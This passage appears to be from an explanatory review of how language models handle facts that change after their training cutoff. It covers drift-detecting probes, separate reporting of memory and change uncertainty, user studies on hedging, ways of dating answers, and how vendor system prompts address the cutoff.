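|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 |
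| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

Only the obsolete-current answers were right at the cutoff. Tuchel had already left Paris when Llama-2's training data ended, so that answer was already a memory error at that point.

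The largest group for every model falls outside these five and consists of other wrong answers to questions that had not drifted. The researchers used this group only for training. On undrifted questions whose answers they could classify, accuracy ranged from 8% (Qwen-2.5-7B) to 24% (Gemma-2-9B). The drift label therefore records only whether a post changed hands and does not show whether the model once knew the answer.

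### Training the probe

For each question, the researchers saved the activations at the first meaningful token of the model's answer. At that point the model has already started to write a name, so the activations can contain information about the person it has chosen. The probe multiplies each of the several thousand numbers in the activation h by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

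P(drifted) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score depends on how far h lies along that direction.

All questions about the same post went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't score well by memorizing which clubs had dismissed their coaches. A probe trained on the whole dataset could also score well by using only the year in the question, because questions about years before the cutoff can't have drifted under the appendix's rule. The researchers therefore kept only questions about years at least one year after the cutoff. This lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average, and a different layer worked best in five of the six models.

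The probe can still use the year in a question as a clue, since an answer for 2026 is more likely to have changed than one for 2024. To measure how much the probe relies on such cues, the researchers removed the time expressions from the questions and scored them with the same probe. Its average AUROC across five models fell from 0.919 to 0.881. Without a year, questions about the same post in 2024 and 2026 look alike, so most of the probe's success must come from telling posts apart.

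Across the six models, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. The first version of the paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, reported 0.83 to 0.95, but it used whichever layer scored best, while the revised version chooses the layer from the training facts alone. The results depend little on the exact cutoff date. In an extension to 18 kinds of relation, the AUROC was 0.882 with the stated cutoffs and 0.840 when the researchers assumed they knew each cutoff only to within a year.

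The existing methods tested averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. They included token entropy, probes trained to recognize correct answers, and semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Semantic entropy misses many stale answers because a model can give the same outdated answer, such as the name of a former coach, all ten times.

The makeup of the dataset also contributes to these poor scores. Average token entropy was 1.12 for right answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations, so the models were less sure of stale answers than of right ones. About 31% of stale recalls were more confident than the median right answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy carried no information. But when most answers in both the drifted and undrifted groups are wrong, entropy is high in both and can't separate them. If a model remembered these posts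 well, the comparison would mostly be between right and stale answers, and entropy might do somewhat better.

### Is drift separate from correctness and uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that drift has its own direction in the activations, independent of the directions for correctness and uncertainty. If so, methods that track only those two properties would miss drift, however well they worked. To test this, they trained probes for correctness and uncertainty in addition to the one for drift, and compared the three.

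They first measured the angles between the probes' weights:

cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

A cosine of 0 means two directions are at a right angle, and 1 means they are the same. No cosine between two probes exceeded 0.14, and the median was 0.033. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The correctness and uncertainty probes were also almost perpendicular, although confidence and correctness are clearly related.

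Correlations between the probes' scores are more informative because they show whether two probes react to the same questions. Drift scores correlated with correctness scores at −0.02 to −0.12, and with uncertainty scores at no more than 0.20 in absolute value. Correctness and uncertainty scores correlated with each other at −0.13 to −0.40.

The researchers then deleted directions from the activations. To remove a direction w, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

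h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The researchers removed the correctness and uncertainty directions together and trained a new drift probe on what was left. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.001. But the correctness probe's AUROC also changed little, by at most 0.008, when they removed the uncertainty and drift directions. Since the test missed the known link between correctness and uncertainty, it can't rule out a link with drift. Models often store the same information in many directions, so the researchers also removed ten directions one after another. The drift probe's AUROC then changed by up to 0.012 when they removed correctness, compared with up to 0.020 for the correctness–uncertainty pair.

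In one comparison without a trained probe, the researchers subtracted the average activation of undrifted questions from that of drifted ones, and did the same for correctness and uncertainty. These directions do overlap, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.60 between drift and uncertainty. The paper's explanation is that unfamiliar names shift all of these averages, and that a trained probe learns to ignore them. That is plausible, but it also means that drifted questions differ from the others in ways connected with uncertainty.

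The weak correlations between scores are good evidence that the drift probe isn't just another measure of confidence. The evidence that confidence-based methods must fail at this task is much weaker.

### What the probe could be reading

Text from before the cutoff contains clues about which posts will change hands. Football clubs replace coaches often, some chairs have served unusually long, and some departures are public knowledge years ahead. Pennsylvania doesn't allow a governor a third consecutive term, so it was already clear from text written in early 2022 that Tom Wolf would leave in January 2023. A probe that picks up such clues forecasts changes rather than detecting them. It would still be useful, since the persistence probability is also a forecast.

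There is older evidence that activations contain this kind of information. In their 2024 study, Fierro and colleagues also trained probes to tell changeable facts, such as a player's team, from fixed ones. The probes were right 74 to 89% of the time on kinds of relation absent from the training data. A classifier that saw only the wording of the sentence templates was right 60 to 64% of the time, and the subjects' popularity didn't explain the difference. All four relations in the drift dataset are changeable, so the drift probe needs finer information, such as how soon a particular post is likely to change.

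To see how far a post's history alone would go, Elbadry and colleagues built a baseline that uses no activations. For each post, it divides the number of changes before the cutoff by the number of years on record, which gives a rate ρ. The score is the probability of at least one change under a constant hazard:

score = 1 − exp(−ρ × (query year − cutoff))

A club that replaced its coach four times in the ten years before the cutoff has ρ = 0.4 and a score of 0.55 two years after the cutoff. A company that changed owners once in those ten years has a score of 0.18.

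| Questions | Volatility baseline (AUROC) | Drift probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coaches | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chairs of organizations | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Company owners | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All four together | 0.709 | 0.905 |
| Posts with no change before the cutoff | 0.500 | 0.777 |

The first five rows cover only questions about posts that had changed hands at least once before the cutoff, which make up 92% of all questions. The baseline can't rank the rest because they all have a rate of zero.

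The probe uses information beyond the average frequency of change. Part of its lead over the baseline comes from comparisons between different kinds of post, which the baseline handles badly. Scoring each relation separately and averaging the results shrinks the gap from 0.196 to 0.139.

The baseline is also a weak forecaster because it ignores how long the current holder has served, when the next election is, and whether anyone has announced a departure. As the governor example in an earlier section showed, a constant hazard can be far off when changes happen on scheduled dates. A fairer test would compare the probe with a forecast that combines all these facts, using records available at the cutoff. Nobody seems to have run that comparison. If the probe still did better, it would have to be using less obvious information.

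Another result fits the forecasting explanation. The researchers used Dolma, a public collection of training text, to count how often the holders of each post appear near a year or a word such as "former" or "since". The probe's AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most, so the probe works best where a model could have read the most about when people took office and left. Dolma isn't the training data of any of the six models, so the counts are only a rough guide to what the models read.

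### Giving the same question to models with different cutoffs

The strongest argument that the probe is not simply forecasting change comes from a comparison between models. The researchers chose posts whose holder changed after one model's cutoff but before another's, and asked both models the same question. Each model's own probe then scored its activations. In twelve pairs of models, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff received the higher drift score was between 0.975 and 0.998. Because the question was the same, the researchers conclude that the scores reflect each model's knowledge rather than properties of the question.

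This result is less decisive because each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on a 2022 cutoff for Llama-2 and a 2024 cutoff for Qwen. Classifiers trained on different labels can disagree about the same question even if both use only its wording. Training a text-only classifier on each model's labels and repeating the comparison would be a good control. If those classifiers also reached 0.98, the original result would be weak evidence about activations.

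It is also unclear how many of the questions were absent from the probes' training data. The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen covers 985 questions, but the test set, a fifth of the dataset, has only about 700. Unless the researchers used cross-validation here, some of the 985 must have been in the training data, which could help explain why these figures are so much higher than the AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 within a single model.

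Even if the comparison holds up on new posts, a forecast based on each model's training data would produce the same pattern. Suppose a chief executive leaves in 2023 after twelve years in office. A model with a 2022 cutoff was trained on data about a long-serving executive, who may leave soon, while a model with a 2024 cutoff was also trained on data about the successor, who probably won't. Their activations could differ in the right way without either model containing any sign of an event missing from its training data.

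Testing the probe on successive checkpoints of one model would avoid some of these problems, because the same probe could score the model before and after it was trained on text reporting a change.

### Does the model use this information?

The researchers also tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. They computed the average difference in activations between stale recalls and right answers about heads of government, then removed that direction while the model answered. None of Llama-2's 300 test answers changed, and at most 9% did in three other models.

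Adding a large amount of the same direction had a larger effect. The stale name's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, fell by 1.7 to 6.5 in the five models tested, while the current holder's rose by up to 4.0. Similar shifts between competing names occurred when the original answer was a confabulation and, in some models, when it was right, so the direction isn't specific to stale answers.

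The intervention also used a different direction from the one the drift probe reads, with an average cosine of only 0.06 between the two. It therefore does not show whether a model ever uses the information behind the probe's score.

### Choosing which answers to look up

A drift score could help a system decide when to search. In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues ranked the test questions by several scores and sent the top 20% to a database that always returned the right dated answer.

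| Score used for ranking | Stale answers found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Token entropy | 45% |
| Volatility baseline | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The correctness probe and the drift probe had the same access to activations, so the training label makes a large difference. Token entropy required checking 29% of questions to match the accuracy that the drift probe gave with 20% checked. On posts that had never changed hands before the cutoff, the drift probe found 48% of the stale answers and entropy found 44%, so most of the drift probe's advantage over entropy disappears there.

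The volatility baseline needs only dated records and no access to the model. A system that has such records could use the baseline to find nearly half of the stale answers, and might find more with a better forecast.

Two of the simulation's numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Accuracy was 71.7% with a random 20% of answers corrected. If a is the accuracy without any lookups, then 0.2 + 0.8a = 0.717, so a is about 65%. But the models were right on at most a quarter of the undrifted questions in the full dataset. Token entropy also found 45% of stale answers, though a score with an AUROC near 0.5 would normally find about 20%. The simulation probably counts stale or correct answers differently from the main test, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

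In a second simulation, the researchers kept only questions for which the model named a real past or present holder. With 20% of these questions checked, the drift probe found an average of 66% of the stale answers across four models, compared with 34% for the best of nine other methods.

### Why a similar probe failed on stored conflicts

The linear probe that Hossain and colleagues trained to detect conflicts between stored names was close to chance. The two results look contradictory, especially since both teams used models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but the tasks differ in several ways:

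| | Drift probe | Conflict detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Whether the post changed hands after the cutoff | Whether the model prefers the older of two names |
| Facts | Some changed, some didn't | All changed |
| Year in the question | Yes | No |
| Activations taken from | The start of the answer | The end of the question |
| Models | Trained for conversation | Base models |
| AUROC | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.47 to 0.66 |

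The second row probably matters most. A probe can do well on the first task by recognizing posts that are likely to change hands. That ability helps much less on the second task, where every post in the data has already changed hands. There the probe has to predict which of two names a particular model will output, which may depend on small differences in how often each name appeared in the training text.

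The conflict detector also had few examples to learn from. Conflicts made up only 2 to 7% of its test questions, and its training set contained 123 to 399 conflicts, depending on the model. Its errors suggest that it partly learned which kinds of post have conflicts. Among questions without a conflict, the detector for Mistral wrongly flagged 29% of those about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives, but only 6 to 13% of those about the three other kinds of post. Conflicts were also most common for heads of state and chief executives.

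One would expect both results if linear probes can read how changeable a post is but not which stored name the model will output. They don't prove this, since the prompts and models also differed. Training both probes on the same activations would be a cleaner test.

### Larger models

No published work appears to have replicated the drift probe on larger models, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for those models. Outsiders can't run the probe on most leading models, because it requires access to the activations.

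Dey and colleagues measured Gemma 3's answers and confidence but didn't train probes. The 12B model's confidence averaged 0.77 on changeable facts and 0.87 on fixed facts with a single answer. Lower confidence on changeable facts therefore isn't limited to the 7B models in the MuLan study, but it could simply reflect poorer memory of those facts.

The closest evidence from much larger models is about documents in the prompt. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Qwen-72B and Llama-70B answered questions using a document that was either still valid or out of date on a given date. The researchers copied the internal state at that date's position from the valid case into the outdated one. This shifted the preference between the two answers by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. A shift of 7.8 logits multiplies the odds by about 2,500.

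Large models can therefore compute whether a document still applies and use the result in their answer. But the prompt stated the dates. For a remembered fact, the model would have to recall when the information was current and estimate how long it was likely to stay true, and this experiment didn't test either ability.

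## Whether to report one uncertainty or two

Suppose a model, or the software around it, has estimated m, the probability that a remembered answer was right at the cutoff, and S, the probability that it has stayed right since. It can show the user both estimates or only their product, mS. Getting the product right usually requires both estimates, so the disagreement is mainly about what the user should see.

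### Saved answers and past dates

One argument for reporting two uncertainties is that people keep answers after the conversation ends. *Academ-AI* (2024) gives examples in academic papers that appear to contain undisclosed AI text. Almost half of them (49.0%) refer to the model's cutoff, as in "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023". Such phrases make AI text easy to spot, so the collection probably overrepresents them.

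A reader can't carry a single confidence figure forward, as noted earlier, but can update separate figures without asking the model again. If the hazard is constant, then

S₂ = S₁^(t₂/t₁)

where t₁ is the elapsed time when the answer was saved and t₂ the elapsed time when someone reads it. Suppose a note gives m = 0.98 and S = 0.88 six months after the cutoff. Eighteen months after the cutoff, S is 0.88³, or 0.68, and overall confidence has fallen from 0.86 to 0.67.

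The formula fails when a change has a scheduled date, as with a governor whose term is ending. "98% sure that she was governor in January 2026, and her term ends in January 2027" is more useful than any value of S, so the second report doesn't have to be a number. A reader who can ask a newer model may not need to update the old answer.

Another argument for reporting both is that some questions involve only one of the doubts. If the cutoff is in 2026, the answer to "Who led the firm in 2023?" depends only on whether the model remembers correctly. This is a good reason to estimate the two separately but a weak reason to report both, because the model can give m as its one figure for such a question. Two figures help when someone reuses an answer for a different purpose. A lawyer who asked who leads the firm now may later need to know who led it at the cutoff. The overall 0.67 makes the name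 look doubtful, although it is 98% certain for the cutoff date.

### A tax threshold and an old handbook

Reporting the two uncertainties separately matters most when it changes what the user checks. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks, one year after the model's cutoff, at what yearly turnover a business must register for sales tax. The model answers 85,000 with 72% confidence, but the owner wants to be at least 95% sure before relying on a figure. The only reference in the office is a tax handbook printed at the time of the cutoff.

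In one country, few people write about the tax, but the threshold rarely changes. In another, every newspaper reports the threshold, but the government changes it often.

| | Rarely discussed, rarely changed | Widely reported, often changed |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the cutoff (m) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Unchanged since then (S) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Overall confidence | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Confidence in the handbook's figure | 0.96 | 0.75 |

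If the handbook is right for its date, m no longer matters once the owner has looked up the threshold, because the handbook gives the figure at the cutoff whether or not the model remembered it. Only S still matters. In the first country, the owner can use the handbook's figure without checking further. In the second, the handbook raises the chance of having the current figure by only three points, so the owner should skip it and call the tax office. An owner who knew only the 72% might trust the handbook in both countries, and would be wrong a quarter of the time in the second.

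The split matters even more if the handbook is older. Suppose its publisher printed it two years before the cutoff, and it disagrees with the model. Either the threshold changed in those two years or the model misremembers it. At the same rates of change, the threshold had a 0.96² = 0.92 chance of staying the same over the two years in the first country and a 0.75² = 0.56 chance in the second. If u is that chance, and a misremembered figure never happens to match the handbook, then

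P(model was right at the cutoff, given the disagreement) = m(1 − u) / (m(1 − u) + 1 − m)

This comes to 19% in the first country and 91% in the second. Neither source now meets the owner's 95% standard. But an owner who can't reach the tax office should use the handbook in the first country and the model in the second, although the model's overall confidence was 72% in both.

### When one figure is enough

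The usual argument for reporting one uncertainty is that the owner wants to know whether 85,000 is right today, and the product of the two probabilities gives the chance that it is. This is correct if the owner has no handbook or telephone to check with, because they can then only rely on the answer or not, and the split makes no difference to that choice. The split also makes little difference if the tax office's website is open, because one current page settles both doubts. The case for reporting two uncertainties therefore depends on an old source being easier to reach than a current one, for example because the current one is in a paid database or the user is offline.

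That situation is rarer when the model can search the web, because elapsed time then counts from the date of the page it finds. For the post with h = 0.25, a three-week-old page gives a persistence probability of 0.99, so reporting a single figure loses almost no information.

The two estimates are still useful before the search, because they show whether any good reference will do or only a recent page.

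This suggests keeping both estimates inside the system and showing the user neither. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. They acknowledge that people often prefer confident, direct answers, but point out that a system can use its uncertainty to decide when to search, ask for clarification, abstain or call in a human. What the system displays is then a separate design choice.

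The drawback is that the user can't tell what the search was supposed to settle. Showing sources helps somewhat. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found less reliance on wrong answers when the system provided sources. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that citations can also raise trust when they support the answer only weakly. A user who knows that the main doubt is whether the fact has changed can at least check the source's date first.

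### Whether models can tell the doubts apart

Splitting the uncertainty incorrectly can be worse than reporting a single figure. If the model swapped the two figures for the second country, the owner would check only the handbook and come away with unjustified confidence.

Current models may well make this mistake. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on units that Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform had absorbed into others. When nothing in the prompt gave a date, 12 of the models gave only the old answer in 89 to 100% of cases. The other four, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer, did so in 6 to 70% of cases, and in 0 to 38% when the system prompt gave a date after the reform. The paper concludes that most models that know the new map still give the old one by default.

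A model in this position might warn that the map could have changed since its cutoff, even though it has already learned of the change. The warning would wrongly attribute a failure of recall to elapsed time and lead the user to look for a newer source than necessary.

There is some evidence that models' uncertainty can be sorted by cause. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorted cases by whether the uncertainty came from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most in the cases labeled ambiguous and least in those labeled knowledge gaps, as expected if the labels are mostly right. Nobody seems to have shown that uncertainty about whether a model remembers a fact correctly can be separated in the same way from uncertainty about whether the fact has since changed.

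But the two uncertainties can be distinguished without relying on the model's assessment of itself. Zhang and Choi's duration model was separate from the systems that answered the questions. They argued that showing the duration lets users see why an answer may be untrustworthy, whereas GPT-4's frequent abstentions did not. For tax thresholds, a publisher's dated records could supply S, so the model would only have to estimate m.

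### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

No published experiment appears to compare one overall figure with separate figures for memory and change. The closest experiments test whether people use expressed uncertainty at all and whether more detail about it helps.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For some of them, half the answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", whether or not the answer was right.

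| | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 64.7% |

The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose by nine points because the AI was so unreliable that distrusting it usually helped. With a more accurate system, the same hedges could do harm. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects overall, which were not statistically significant. In the group shown that version, when the AI was right, people answered correctly 94.8% of the time if its answer had no hedge and 83.1% if it had one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also describes earlier work in which hedging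 made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Others mentioned hard questions, legal liability or an attempt to seem human. None of the reasons in the paper is that the information might be out of date. That is unsurprising for a search engine answering medical questions, but it suggests that a general hedge won't make people think of elapsed time.

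Hedges work better when they follow the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who read the standard explanations.

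Matching the wording to the model's confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", narrowed this gap, but it didn't make people's answers more accurate because they knew too little to correct the model. Because the confidence came from token probabilities, the wording would be "I am sure" even for an outdated answer, if the model had learned it well.

Adding detail may also backfire. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people an AI's medical answers with no uncertainty shown, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each word. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, and the step scores made them search the web less and check fewer links. No version reliably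 improved accuracy. The versions also differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the number of scores may not have caused these effects. Two numbers are also far less to read than a diagram of an argument.

Explaining where doubt comes from has had little effect so far. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people saw an AI's verdict on a claim and how certain it was. Some also saw which pieces of evidence had affected that certainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports on what appears to be the same experiment. People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 whether they saw this explanation or none. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, so they did respond to the amount of doubt. But they could already see the evidence,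 and the explanation gave them no reason to look elsewhere.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran a larger test of warnings with 500 people. Those who saw cards describing the risks of using AI for health information trusted it less than those who saw only the standard disclaimer (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale), but they were no more confident about when to rely on it. Explaining why the errors arise had no significant effect on either measure. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely mentioned what they would verify or how. Similarly, a nurse scheduler in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) asked "what do I do with the uncertainty??" about a forecast display.

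These results are a reason not to show two percentages with every answer. They are weaker evidence against telling the user which doubt is larger, because that takes only one caveat and, unlike the warnings in Zhou and colleagues' study, suggests a particular check. For the frequently changed tax threshold, the model could give its answer and add that the owner should confirm it with the tax office because the figure may have changed since the cutoff. For the obscure one, it could recommend any reliable handbook from around the cutoff.

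Whether people would follow such advice is unknown. An experiment could offer them an old handbook for free and a current source for a fee, then compare three reports: the overall figure alone, both figures, and the overall figure with the larger doubt named. The main outcome would be which source they consult, since all three reports could lower trust by the same amount.

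## How to word and date an answer

The simplest way to handle uncertainty about change is to put a date in the answer. "Keir Starmer was prime minister in January 2026" will always be true, whereas "Keir Starmer is prime minister" stopped being true on 20 July. The probability that the dated sentence is right is m, the chance that the memory was right at the cutoff, and does not depend on the persistence probability.

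Dating an answer leaves the reader to judge whether the fact has since changed. This works only if the reader understands the date the way the model used it.

### What "as of 2026" can mean

A date attached to a statement can refer to at least four different moments. Suppose someone asks a model in August 2026 how many people live in an English district. The model learned a census figure of 141,000 from training data that ends in January 2026.

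| Date | What happened then | Wording that uses this date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The census counted the residents | "The district had 141,000 people in March 2021." |
| June 2022 | The statistics office published the count | "Figures published in June 2022 put it at 141,000." |
| January 2026 | The model's training data ended | "The latest figure I know of is 141,000, and my information ends in January 2026." |
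| August 2026 | The user asked the question | "The district has 141,000 people today." |

"As of 2026, the district has 141,000 people" could be a loose version of either of the last two wordings, but it sounds like a recent count, and nobody counted the population in 2026. The March 2021 wording is the safest because it stays true however much the district has grown. The January 2026 wording usefully adds that the model had seen no newer figure by then.

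For an officeholder, the year alone can be too imprecise, even if everyone agrees on what it refers to. Britain had two prime ministers in 2026, so "As of 2026, the prime minister is Keir Starmer" was true in the spring and false in the autumn. Giving the month as well solves this.

The worst mistake is to put the query date on knowledge that ends at the cutoff. A model with today's date in its prompt can easily write "As of August 2026, Keir Starmer is prime minister". This is worse than giving no date, because it looks as though someone has checked. For the post with h = 0.25 and m = 0.98, a sentence has a 98% chance of being true if it is dated January 2026, but an 85% chance if it is dated August 2026.

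### Valid time and transaction time

Database designers faced this problem in the 1980s. Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn, in *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (1985), distinguished valid time, when a fact is true in the world, from transaction time, when the database records it. They sorted databases by which of the two they keep:

- A static database keeps only the latest value.
- A static rollback database keeps transaction time, so it can show what it contained on any past date.
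- A historical database keeps valid time, so it can show what was true on a past date according to the latest information.
- A temporal database keeps both.

Take a tax office that records the turnover at which businesses must register for sales tax. On 5 April 2024, a clerk enters 83,000, valid from 1 April. This is a misprint, and the true figure is 85,000. Another clerk notices on 10 June 2025 and corrects it. The government then raises the threshold to 90,000 from 1 April 2026, but the office enters the change only on 20 April. A temporal database never deletes anything, so it ends up with four rows:

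| Threshold | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded on | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83,000 | 1 April 2024 | open | 5 April 2024 | 10 June 2025 |
| 85,000 | 1 April 2024 | open | 10 June 2025 | 20 April 2026 |
| 85,000 | 1 April 2024 | 1 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | still stands |
| 90,000 | 1 April 2026 | open | 20 April 2026 | still stands |

The correction replaced the 83,000 row with another covering the same period, so according to the database that figure was never true. The real change gave the 85,000 row an end date, so that figure stays true for the two years before the change. Someone who asks today what the threshold was on 1 May 2025 gets 85,000, but gets 83,000 if they ask what the database contained that day. A court might need to know the second figure if a business had relied on it.

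A language model is roughly a database that stopped accepting entries at its cutoff. A model that learned the contents of the example database on 1 May 2025 would answer 83,000, a memory error inherited from its source. One that learned them on 1 January 2026 would answer 85,000, which is stale by June. McDermott complained that programs used the same erase operation to correct an error and to record a change. Keeping two dates per row avoids that.

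Valid time, unlike transaction time, can also lie in the future. If the government announces the new threshold in February, the clerk can enter it that month with a valid time starting in April. A model's training data can also contain scheduled changes, and this affects how the model should word an answer after the scheduled date.

### How Wikipedia and Wikidata date their statements

People may read a Wikipedia article, like a saved model answer, years after it was written. Wikipedia's Manual of Style advises against words such as "currently", "recently" and "now" in most articles, because statements that use them can go out of date without any visible sign. It recommends giving a date instead, as in "as of August 2026". A template called "As of" prints that phrase and adds the article to a hidden category for that month or year, so that other editors can find and update statements that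 may be out of date.

A date stamp helps the reader judge a sentence and helps maintainers see what to check next. A company that stores thousands of model answers in its own documents could use date stamps to find the ones that need checking, provided the model writes the stamps in a consistent form.

Wikidata separates the dates more strictly. An editor can qualify a statement with a start time, an end time or a point in time, all of which are valid times. Starmer's term as prime minister has a start time of 5 July 2024 and an end time of 20 July 2026, while a population figure has a point in time. The date an editor consulted the source goes in the reference, under "retrieved".

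Wikidata also ranks competing values. When someone new takes over a post, the former holder keeps the normal rank and editors can give the new holder the preferred rank. They reserve the deprecated rank mainly for values that were never right, including ones that people once believed. So a reader can tell an expired fact from a mistaken one without comparing dates.

A missing end date is ambiguous, because it can mean that the person is still in office or that nobody has recorded the departure. Editors can remove the ambiguity by stating that there is no end date, but they often leave the field empty.

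### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (1 September 2026) contains the instructions that Claude Fable 5.1 received in Anthropic's own apps. It gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026. Claude should answer like "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" talking to someone from the current date, which Anthropic's software fills in.

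This gives the model both dates it needs to work out the elapsed time. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, explains that the current date comes so late in the prompt because a system can store its processing of a prompt and reuse it up to the first word that differs, so anything that changes belongs at the end.

The rest of the cutoff section covers both kinds of doubt. These are its main instructions in paraphrase, matched to the doubt they seem to concern:

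| Situation | What Claude should do | Kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't certain that something it recalls is true and relevant | State the doubt and suggest web search for newer information | Memory |
| It can't verify a web address, figure, name or other fact | State this next to the fact | Memory |
| It has no real basis for an answer | Admit that it doesn't know | Memory |
| The question is about current news or officeholders | Give the latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and point to web search | Change |
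| Its knowledge could have been superseded | Mention this and point to web search | Change |
| A user describes an event after the cutoff | Neither confirm nor deny it without searching | Change |

The wording in the first row blurs the distinction. If Claude is unsure where a minor painter was born, an old reference book would do as well as a web search, and "newer" wrongly suggests that the birthplace might have changed. "A reliable source" would be a better phrase.

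Anthropic also tells Claude that it "only mentions the cutoff when relevant", without defining relevance. But the next sentence, "Wherever its knowledge could be superseded, Claude says so", covers almost everything if taken literally, since even a past Tour de France winner can later be stripped of the title. One way to reconcile the two is for Claude to warn often that a fact may have changed, but name the cutoff only sometimes. Without a date, though, the reader can't tell whether the warning covers two months or two years.

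A better test of relevance would be whether the fact has a real chance of having changed since the cutoff and whether the change would matter for what the user is going to do. By that test, the cutoff is worth mentioning for a chief executive's name in a letter but not for the winner of the 1998 World Cup. The prompt also includes an instruction for Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer, which limits the damage from too many warnings.

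Anthropic doesn't include the sentences about unverified figures and missing knowledge in every model's prompt. The published 9 November version of the Claude Opus 5 prompt has an almost identical cutoff section without them. Its only remaining instruction for doubtful memories is to suggest a search for newer information, so it separates the two doubts less clearly. An older prompt, for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), already included the comparison with an informed person talking to someone from a later date, and the advice to acknowledge that an answer about an officeholder may be outdated.

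According to Anthropic, updates to these texts don't apply to the API, so companies that use it to build products on Claude need to write their own instructions about dates. Willison found that the published prompt leaves out blocks that depend on which features are on. When he asked Fable 5.1 about one of its tools, it described several such blocks, including one on web search and citations. How Claude should date an answer after a search may therefore depend on unpublished text.

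Fable 5.1 is also no longer the latest version. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and published a prompt for it the same day, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026).

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, draws the distinction more explicitly. In its list of causes of uncertainty, the 2025 versions separate a lack of knowledge or reliable sources from outdated information. Under the spec, the assistant should express doubt when that would or should affect what the user does, which is close to the test of relevance suggested above. It should normally avoid exact percentages unless the user asks for them or is a professional who would expect them.

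The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A dated answer has no obvious place in this ranking. "Keir Starmer was prime minister in January 2026" is a confident right answer to a question about January. For a user who asked about August, it is closer to no answer, though it's more useful than a refusal because the user learns which name to check. A developer who grades answers with this ranking would need to decide whether to grade the sentence on its accuracy or on how well it answers the user's question.

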